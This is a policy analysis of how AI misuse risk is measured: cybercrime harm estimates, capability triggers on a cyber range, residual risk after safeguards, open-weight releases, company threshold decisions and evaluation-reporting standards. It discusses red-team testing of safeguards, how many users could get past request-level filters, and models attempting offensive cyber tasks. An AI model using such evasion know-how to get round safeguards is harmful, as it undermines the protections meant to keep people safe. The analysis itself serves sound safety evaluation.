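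The assumption that defence cancels none of the added harm matters most for common crime, where the researchers think defensive AI is most mature. If defence cancelled half of the added harm from common crime, the total would drop to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, nearly all from attacks on large companies.

The $67.9 billion figure is relative to a world without AI and does not account for the models criminals already have, so it is not the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview.

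### The cut to 1.5%

To compare ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for access through a public interface. They guess a factor of 2 for open weights, which gives $135.8 billion, and about 0.6 for a public interface with stronger safety filters, which gives $39.3 billion. The total falls to $0.32 billion for vetted access and to less than $0.01 billion for internal use.

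They also calculate how far exposure would have to fall to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

Safeguards would therefore have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure from public access, leaving about 1.5%. The permitted exposure rises to about 7% if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and falls to about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. Vetted access meets the target only because the researchers guess that it excludes nearly all criminals. If the true factors for vetted access were slightly more than three times their estimates, the total would exceed $1 billion. The researchers intend auditors to check the 1.5% against evidence on identity checks, monitoring and the security of the model's weights, and they don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

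The researchers use $1 billion as a rough reference for a yearly total, but SB 53 sets that threshold for a single incident, which is a very different measure. In their table, only the two most advanced kinds of attack have an average loss above $1 billion, and the extra attempts produce about 0.0026 successes of those kinds a year, or one every 380 years. The true chance of a billion-dollar incident could be higher, because the table also implies 0.35 extra successful supply-chain attacks a year, with an average loss of $500 million, and some of those could cost twice the average.

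### A common trigger for cyber safeguards

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole cyber range in a fixed test setup with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. This would be the lowest in a series of triggers, with higher ones for finding software vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

One advantage of the proposal is that companies would find it easier to agree on whether a model had ever finished the range than on whether a 5% or 10% success rate was too high. It would also have applied the same trigger to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first models to finish the range, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold.

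The dollar calculation does little to support this trigger. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to even a model that never completes the range would add about $49.9 billion in harm, because the total still includes the common crimes. An assessor who applied Koessler and colleagues' approach to these figures would find no range score low enough to keep the harm below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues say the trigger doesn't depend on their harm estimate, and they justify it by the change from no completions to some.

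They also add a statistical rule that is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. The trigger applies only if the lower limit of the exact 95% interval for the success rate is above zero. But with one success in n runs, that limit is

lower limit = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is always above zero. It is about 0.25% for one success in ten runs and 0.0025% for one in a thousand. A single success therefore always meets the rule, and the interval provides no protection against a lucky run.

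A stricter rule could require the lower limit to exceed 5%, which would take at least three successes in ten runs. The first version of Mythos Preview would have narrowly passed. GPT-5.5's result would have depended on which of its three published counts the assessor used. The companies would also have to agree on the 5% threshold, and the researchers hoped to avoid that kind of argument.

Acting on one success is defensible because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 linked steps by guessing, so one completion is good evidence that it can sometimes do the whole attack. The greater danger is probably missing a capable model. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and testers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would therefore have a reason to choose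 fewer runs. The researchers want companies to fix the number of runs in advance but don't say what it should be.

The fixed budget could also miss a capable model, because an attacker can spend more than 100 million tokens.

### Why the method gives no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues also applied the method to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars. They did not arrive at an estimate of expected harm, concluding that the evidence can't yet support one.

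For cyberattacks, an assessor can correct a bad estimate using data on breaches and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no data on attempts, success rates or casualties. Their rarity does limit how high the risk could have been, but only loosely. Even thirty years without a successful attack would be compatible with a yearly chance of nearly 10%, since a risk that high would produce no successes in thirty years about 5% of the time. Such a record would also be a poor guide to the risk once attackers have better tools.

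There is also no biological equivalent of the cyber range. The researchers found no test that covers the whole chain, still leaves room for models to improve, and has been checked by independent groups. They consider Anthropic's expert uplift trials the closest, but other groups can't repeat them. The trial results also don't rise steadily from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

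Better information may also have a limited effect, because some stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. Take an invented chain with two information stages and two physical ones. Without a model, the attacker has a 50% chance at each information stage, and 5% and 10% at the physical stages:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.125%

If a model raises both information stages to 90%, the overall chance becomes about 0.4%. Even perfect information couldn't raise it above 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). Still, with one attempt a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the increase from 0.125% to 0.4% would add about 28 expected deaths a year.

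Attackers may also have several ways to complete a difficult stage. Suppose the 5% stage has four independent methods, each with a 5% chance of success, and the attacker can try them all. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and the upper limit on the whole chain rises from 0.5% to almost 1.9%. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that treating each stage as a single obstacle can understate the risk. The warning applies less when a lone novice can make only one attempt or when the same inspection would stop all four methods. In those cases, the choice rule from the six-step method fits better.

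Automation could weaken the physical limits too. The researchers cite AI systems that design experiments for non-specialists, and others that link AI agents to robots and smart glasses to help with lab work. None of these demonstrates a complete attack, but if automation raised the 10% stage in the example to 50%, the upper limit would be five times higher. The researchers think the physical barriers still matter today, but want assessors to keep checking them.

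One proposal for a future biological trigger would have experts estimate how much a model helps at each stage, then use a simulation to combine their ranges into an overall uplift ratio. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated ratios exceeded a threshold, such as 2, and the improvement came mainly from the physical and practical stages. Read literally, a 10% chance of doubling an attacker's success would be enough. This is cautious, but with so little evidence, the experts' ranges would probably be very wide. That alone could push the 90th percentile above 2, even if the experts' best guess was that the model hardly helped.

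## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

When using test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, an assessor can easily confuse what the model can do without safeguards with how much risk remains after accounting for safeguards and the release condition. The release condition is how people can reach the model (open weights, a public interface, vetted access or internal use only). A company can truthfully say both that its model has a dangerous capability and that releasing it adds little risk. Strong safeguards are no evidence that the capability is absent, and someone may get past them or steal the model.

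### Risk before and after safeguards

In the earlier invented example, 4% of people succeeded at a proxy task with internet search and 12% with a new model. Suppose the 12% comes from a test with safeguards off. Suppose also that the safeguards would stop 90% of the people who tried to misuse the model, and that those people would go back to internet search:

success rate with safeguards = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%

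The uplift is 3 without safeguards and 1.2 with them. An assessor should compare the 3 with a capability threshold and use the 1.2 when judging a release.

A claim that safeguards "block 90%" is much weaker if it refers to requests rather than people. If each person can make ten independent attempts, about 65% of people will get through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The success rate is then about 9.2% and the uplift 2.3. Anyone checking the claim needs to know which meaning is intended.

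Most of the documents cover both questions, in different terms:

| Document | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| US dual-use definition | Whether the model performs very well at dangerous tasks, or easily could | Not considered |
| AI 800-1 | Capability tests | "Residual risk" of the planned release |
| EU Code of Practice | Which risk tier the model has reached | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
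| OpenAI's framework | Whether the model is High or Critical | Whether safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough |
| Anthropic's policy | Whether the model can give the help described in CB-1 or CB-2 | Whether users become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

Google's cyber threshold is harder to apply because it refers to additional expected harm, which depends on more than the model's abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google's.

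Companies have tended to assess what a model can do more fully than the risk it poses. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the usual practice as comparing test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk.

### The EU's risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, a provider identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards or security measures and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the EU market.

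To decide what is acceptable, the provider defines risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and set in advance. The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, so reaching a tier doesn't rule out release. Under the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the decision to proceed depends on whether the risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a "go/no-go" decision.

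The main benefit is that a provider can't quietly lower its standards just before a release. It can still revise its tiers, but it must record how and why in a changelog. The main weakness is that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk, as CSET notes. Two providers could follow the Code carefully and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

The company frameworks that the Code builds on define risk tolerance poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its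 score suggests. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

One recommendation is to pair each measure of danger with a measure of control. For example, a company might commit that if a model can complete a simulated network attack, its safeguards must withstand a red team for a stated number of hours, and that it will pause development or release if they don't. This links the two measures, but an outsider can still check each one separately.

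### Testing the safeguards

A claim about residual risk is only as reliable as the evidence that the safeguards work. In Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to test whether a red team can misuse the model despite its safeguards.

The developer chooses the goal and the measure of success before the test. Otherwise it could dismiss a partial success as harmless, or the red team could count any rude answer as a success. If the real goal is too dangerous to attempt, the red team gets a proxy task, which should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. People who fail at an easier task would probably fail at the real one too, but failure at a harder proxy would be only weak evidence that they couldn't cause the real harm.

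The institute wants the red team to match the actor in the threat profile:

- **Skill.** Members should have the relevant expertise, be independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail.
- **Time and resources.** Where the team has less than a real attacker, the developer compensates by giving it more access or splitting the task into easier parts.
- **Information.** The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would.
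- **Access.** The developer considers every level an attacker might have, from a limited interface to the model's weights, and finds the lowest one at which the team succeeds.

The institute also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability for the red team, since testers who fear a lawsuit may not try everything a criminal would. Testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product shows how much protection each layer adds. If the developer then adds safeguards, the red team should test again.

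Time is probably the hardest thing to match. Suppose a red team spends 400 hours without getting past the safeguards. If successes occur at a constant rate r per hour, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is given by

e^(−400r) = 0.05

r ≈ 0.0075

That is about one success every 130 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spent ten hours trying after release, they could succeed about 75 times. One success might be enough, because whoever finds it can tell everyone else. The institute therefore asks developers to consider how quickly they could fix a weakness once it became public.

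### Leaving a margin of safety

AI 800-1 defines a "margin of safety" as a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the actual risk afterwards, when attackers may have learned new ways to misuse the model. It recommends a larger margin when the possible harm is more severe or the risk estimate is less certain.

This buffer makes more sense as the room between the estimated risk and the highest risk the developer would accept, because a developer can't choose the actual risk. Suppose a company will accept two extra successes per hundred attempts at the proxy task. If its safeguards stop 90% of people, the model adds 0.8 successes, well within the limit. If they stop 90% of requests instead, it adds 5.2, which exceeds the limit. A company that isn't sure which description fits its safeguards therefore has no margin.

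This reading requires an acceptable limit, which a developer following AI 800-1 may never have set. The institute asks developers to record why the risks of a release were within their "risk tolerances", but they could write down those tolerances after seeing the results.

### Why open weights change the judgement

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the residual risk is close to the risk without safeguards, plus whatever risk people can add through further training and better tools. People can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's monitoring and filters, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't withdraw the copies if it later discovers a danger.

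A few protections may survive. The institute's list includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model so that later changes are less likely to remove its safeguards. The institute warns that such measures vary widely in effectiveness. Barriers outside the model, such as controls on physical materials, also remain.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how to test an open model while keeping the questions apart. For the capability tests, CAISI ran the American comparison models with their outer safeguards off. For the safeguard tests, it switched them back on to match the public versions. (The refusal training inside each model stayed active throughout, so the capability scores could be slightly too low.)

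GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's test. It never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. This gap is serious because a real attacker has no reason to reveal a malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though CAISI graded willingness and detail, not accuracy. CAISI called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 because it did not test a version with the refusals removed.

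Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is harder to judge against a threshold. The company released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed the 32-step cyber range in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

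The institutes found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models, but capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. An absolute threshold depends only on the second finding. Under the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, a single completed attack would be enough to require stronger safeguards. For a model whose weights were about to be published, the only reliable response would have been to delay or cancel their release.

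AI 800-1 suggests offering a model through an interface before publishing its weights, so that the developer can see how people use it. Eleven days of interface access is a short time to learn much about that use. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights.

Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can help. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. GLM-5.2 had similar cyber abilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. If those gaps are typical, safeguarding a dangerous capability gives defenders several months to prepare.

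The EU Code takes this into account for theft. A provider doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a model that is worse than a freely available one. However, a model could be worse overall and still better at biology, and the commitment doesn't specify whether to compare overall or specific capabilities. An assessor should probably compare the capabilities in the threat profile.

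### Danger shown or danger not ruled out

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company needs a rule for when to strengthen its safeguards. The rule can require stronger safeguards only when the evidence shows that the model is dangerous, or whenever the evidence fails to rule that out.

Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on the cyber range. If a model completes two of ten runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is 3% to 56%. Because that interval includes 10%, the tests neither show that the model crossed the threshold nor rule it out. The company would act under the precautionary rule but carry on under a rule that requires evidence of a crossing.

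The rules also create different incentives. If a company has to act only when danger is shown, it can avoid a finding by running few tests. Under the precautionary rule, weak testing counts against the company. It would have to apply safeguards even if the model failed the task in all ten of ten runs, and the model would have to fail 36 runs in a row to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 10%. This seems a strong reason to prefer the precautionary rule, at least where the possible harm is very large and testing is affordable.

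Precautionary safeguards can also block legitimate biologists and security researchers, with no benefit if the alarm was false. As models get near-perfect scores on the cheaper tests, evaluators may also become unable to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Nearly every new model would then get the same classification, which would no longer help distinguish between them.

The EU Code is partly precautionary. Its recitals let providers use less advanced methods only if these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. They also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data is inadequate, but the stated consequence is only that providers should take current trends in development and adoption into account when identifying risks.

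### What companies have decided

| Model | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Treated as having reached the threshold now called CB-1 | Precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Below Google's CBRN uplift level 1 | Company's assessment |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber capability possible | Not ruled out |
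| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cyber | Company's finding |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Treated as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2 | Company's assessment |

Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4. Its own trial had found a significant uplift in planning, though the company did not claim to have shown that the model crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe the classification decision as provisional and precautionary. Anthropic later kept the same classification for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

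OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. When it released GPT-5 soon after, it again said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold, but treated it as High. These classifications show that OpenAI wasn't confident enough to rule out that the models could help a novice make a weapon, but they aren't proof that the models could.

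On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical cyber model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, so waiting for proof could have left Astra without them for several weeks.

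OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after classifying it as Critical. According to Axios, the company planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The release is consistent with the classification only if that restriction and the other safeguards reduce the risk enough, so an outside assessor should check whether they do.

The CB-1 and CB-2 decisions are the hardest to check. In its April 2026 system card for Opus 4.7, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". The threshold's wording was too loose for a firm judgement, and the version of Anthropic's policy then in force didn't specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model had crossed it.

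Anthropic acknowledged that the wording of the CB-2 threshold, taken "at face value", already covered Opus 4.7 and many other models, because they gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. It still decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because such a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address.

This has some merit, because almost any capable scientific assistant would significantly help a team of scientists, and a threshold that included every such assistant would not be much use. But Anthropic was cautious about the lower threshold and relied on its own view of the intended meaning for the higher one, where the potential harm is greater. Outsiders can't reliably predict decisions made that way.

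Anthropic has since rewritten CB-2 to require that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist. If it applied the new wording to Opus 5.5, "not CB-2" meant something different in September than it did in April. The two decisions don't show that the later model is no more dangerous.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber, introduced safeguards and a vetted-access programme, and published its test results. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to meet.

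Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to show that company thresholds are inconsistent, since Mythos Preview looked more capable on the cyber range. The range alone is weak evidence that it is more capable. Mythos Preview completed the range six times and GPT-5.5 twice, but by Fisher's exact test, equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. CAISI's later results were mixed. Mythos Preview scored higher on developing software exploits, 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on capture-the-flag exercises, 71% to 66%.

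OpenAI also had to use some judgment to decide that the results, taken together, were enough. Its High threshold refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, but the cyber range has no active defenders.

Anthropic, the company without a cyber threshold, chose the tighter release condition by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. This is a good reason not to treat a missing threshold as proof of carelessness.

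Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview was discretionary, so it doesn't make the threshold unnecessary. The company could have released the model to everyone without crossing any cyber threshold in its policy, and outsiders could not have known beforehand what it would decide. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion across the industry, with phrases such as "may consider" qualifying major steps like pausing development.

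SB 53 may even discourage companies from adding thresholds. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the law doesn't penalise a company for missing an industry-wide standard. OpenAI could have broken its commitment on cyber safeguards in April 2026, but Anthropic had no equivalent commitment.

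## Making measurements comparable across documents

OpenAI and Anthropic judged similar models by different rules in April 2026, and outsiders had no common scale for comparing the two decisions. Assessments under the laws and drafts are also hard to compare, because each one leaves different choices to the assessor.

| Document | Harm unit | Baseline | Test | Burden of proof | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
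| AI 800-1 | None | Existing tools, including AI models | A menu of methods | Developer explains why the risk fits its own tolerance | Independent red team suggested |
| EU Code | None, provider sets its own tiers | None fixed | None named, but tests must be valid and reproducible | Provider must find the risk acceptable before release | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, single incident | Partial, through the exclusion for public information | None | None for release | No audit required |
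| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Probably the same as SB 53 | None | None for release | No audit required |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | 2021 tools for biology, none for cyber | None fixed | Company's judgement | Voluntary |
| Google | "Severe", no figure | No generative AI | None fixed | Company's judgement | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Comparable to COVID-19 for CB-2 | None for CB-1, 2023 models as an example for CB-2 | None fixed | Recommends a safety argument | Voluntary |

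American legislators have set thresholds for how much harm counts, and companies are more likely than legislators to specify a baseline, but nobody has specified a test that connects the two. A developer in California could assess catastrophic risk with a multiple-choice quiz or an eight-week laboratory trial, so two honest summaries might have almost nothing in common. Outside checks are also rarely required, although Illinois will add annual audits for larger companies in 2027.

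Governments and companies could agree on vocabulary, test conditions, reporting or the threshold. Each would solve a different problem, and they don't have to agree on all four at once.

### Vocabulary

Agreeing on terms takes little effort and would prevent some false comparisons. The GovAI researchers noticed that the first draft of AI 800-1 used both "capabilities of concern" and "dangerous capabilities", and asked NIST to use only the second, which British guidance and several company frameworks already used.

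"Uplift" is harder to compare across documents. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI and CAISSI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the published results are scores for about 30 models answering the questions, with the best at roughly 67%. They don't compare people who have a model with people who don't, so the 67% isn't comparable to the uplift ratios in Anthropic's system cards.

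A shared glossary would not make any test more accurate. Two assessors could agree on what uplift means and still measure it with different people, tasks and baselines.

### Test conditions

Small changes in a test can hide a large change in a model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe what happened when OpenAI gave two of its models an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question, and both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The improvement was invisible in OpenAI's results, probably because the easier version had reached its ceiling. (SecureBio published its recommendation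 after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.)

NIST has started drafting common conditions for tests like this. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and appears not to have been finalised.

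In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its most useful advice is that evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but may need different prompts to get the best out of each model. Identical prompts would understate the performance of whichever model they suited less, even though the comparison would look fair.

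The network also wants evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a handful set aside for early exploration. This prevents evaluators from fitting their prompts to the questions they report, but it makes the score less precise. If a model gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points when all 100 questions in a test count toward the final score, and about 21 points when only 22 do. An assessor with a short test would probably do better to tune on somebody else's questions.

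NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). If a model gets 17 of 33 questions right and gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is 52%, with no uncertainty. If those 33 questions are a random sample of the problems an attacker might face, its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. Misuse assessments nearly always need generalized accuracy, but companies often publish only benchmark accuracy. NIST tested its statistical models on 22 AI models and three general benchmarks, none of which tests misuse.

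Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that AI 800-2 should treat reliability, as well as accuracy, as a goal of evaluation. To see why this matters for misuse, suppose two models each score 50% on ten tasks. One always solves the same five, and the other solves each of the ten about half the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly will eventually solve all ten with the second model, but never more than five with the first.

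These documents leave out much of what matters most in assessing misuse risk. The network excludes uplift trials, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, whose marginal-risk framework is an early attempt at comparability, was still pointing to gaps in agent testing in November 2026. He objected that earlier methods checked only the final outcome and missed errors along the way, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

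International standards bodies have not set a common way to measure dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives general guidance on AI risk, but neither specifies a test for these capabilities. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on standards for "high-risk" AI systems, which the EU AI Act regulates separately from general-purpose models.

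### A common design for uplift trials

For uplift trials, the most detailed proposal is the framework that Gupta and colleagues used at Amazon. It specifies who may take part, which stages of an attack a plan must cover, and how large the attack must be (at least 100 casualties, twice California's figure). It also sets a decision rule before the trial starts. Besides measuring the improvement over public tools, the researchers check whether experts rate the model's instruction as good as an expert's in at least 10% of cases, whether the model gives technical instruction in more than 70% of plans, and whether the plans look likely enough to succeed. A weapon type counts only if it meets every criterion.

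Two of these criteria did not distinguish between weapon types in the Amazon trial, because all four types met both. Technical instruction appeared in at least 96% of plans for every type, and the share of expert-level ratings ranged from 19% for biology to 69% for chemistry. The researchers call expert-level instruction a baseline ability that no longer differentiates domains.

A worse problem is that the rule requiring an improvement of at least 10% of the scale can miss large relative increases in small risks. In the biological part of the trial, the lowest average rating of the chance that a model-assisted plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the increase on that rating could not have reached the required 10 percentage points. A rise from 0.5% to 2.6% would be a roughly fivefold increase and still not count. The trial could have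 confirmed uplift through another measure, such as the accuracy of the plans, but a common rule for rare catastrophes should probably include a ratio as well as a difference.

### Reporting

An assessor can report a test clearly even if nobody agrees on how to run it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It has 28 questions in six groups:

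- the threat the test relates to, and an example question;
- how the evaluators built and marked the test;
- the model version, safeguards and elicitation;
- the scores and their uncertainty;
- human performance or another comparison;
- the conclusion, and what results would have changed it.

Some questions are alternatives (for human or automatic marking, for example), so at most 23 apply to any one test.

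Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write STREAM, applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. OpenAI's best-documented test fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one company, so each company could have improved its report by adopting practices the others already used. For the virology test, for example, Google DeepMind gave uncertainty intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals.

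No company met the other seven criteria. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because without that statement a reader can't tell whether any score would have led the company to call its model dangerous.

The comparison covers three reports from a short period, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most. They used a rubric, discussed their disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies, but they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

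A perfect STREAM score would show only that a company described its test well. McCaslin and colleagues say the checklist doesn't grade the quality of the test or the company's conclusion. It also doesn't cover uplift trials, red-teaming or cyber tests, although they think it would be fairly easy to extend.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in its comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 that vague documents often fail their intended readers. It asked NIST to explain the purpose of each document it recommends and to have developers consult those readers. This is a sensible addition to any checklist, since a regulator deciding whether to delay a release and a scientist who wants to repeat the test need different reports.

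### The threshold itself

A common threshold, such as the cyber trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, would make companies strengthen their safeguards at the same point only if they also tested their models under the same conditions. Suppose every company had agreed to act when a model scored 50% on the virology test. Both o1 and o3 would have crossed that threshold on the single-answer version but not on the harder one, so a company could have avoided the rule by using the harder version, without changing its model.

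Models that cross the same capability threshold would still pose different risks, depending on their safeguards and release conditions. In comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, GovAI researchers asked NIST to include capability thresholds so that risk estimates alone wouldn't decide whether a company could release a model. That seems right for now. An agreed capability threshold is achievable for cyber misuse, but biology still has no equivalent of the cyber range.

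### Grading the company frameworks

Outsiders have also tried to compare the company frameworks directly. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

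| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Analysis and evaluation, which includes quantified thresholds, has the lowest combined score. Companies could fix much of their governance by copying one another, but their low scores on risk tolerance suggest there is much less to copy on measurable thresholds. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, so they may have nobody on staff whose job is to check the measurements independently.

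The grades measure documents, not conduct, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview would not have raised its score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether commitments are present more than how good they are, and that scoring involves judgement. Their criteria come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders, so a different idea of good risk management might have produced a different ranking. The scores are also out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

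### Is it too early for standards?

The trade group SIIA thought the first draft of NIST's AI 800-1 included practices that no one knew how to carry out. It wanted NIST to give technical guidance where it existed and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also warned that unrealistic expectations could expose companies to legal risk, which is a fair concern when legislators borrow from voluntary guidance.

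NIST later moved some way towards this idea by asking commenters on AI 800-2 which practices were established and which were still emerging. But a company under pressure will skip anything labelled aspirational. The objection is also much weaker against reporting than against thresholds, because a company doesn't need a mature science to state how many runs it made, which model it tested and whether the safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues point out that medicine, psychology and machine learning all adopted reporting rules to deal with unreliable results.

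Publishing a standard test also risks contamination, because models may be trained on its questions. Questions about weapons might also help an attacker. Scale and CAISSI therefore kept DualChem's questions private. NIST started a wider programme of blind testing in July 2026, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that it will begin by testing models that process images and text, not by testing for misuse.

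Outsiders can't repeat a test if its details are secret. As a workable compromise, STREAM proposes that the developer leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. The developer can usually still publish one example question with the sensitive words removed. Reed and colleagues note that a single question carries far less risk of contamination than a whole benchmark.

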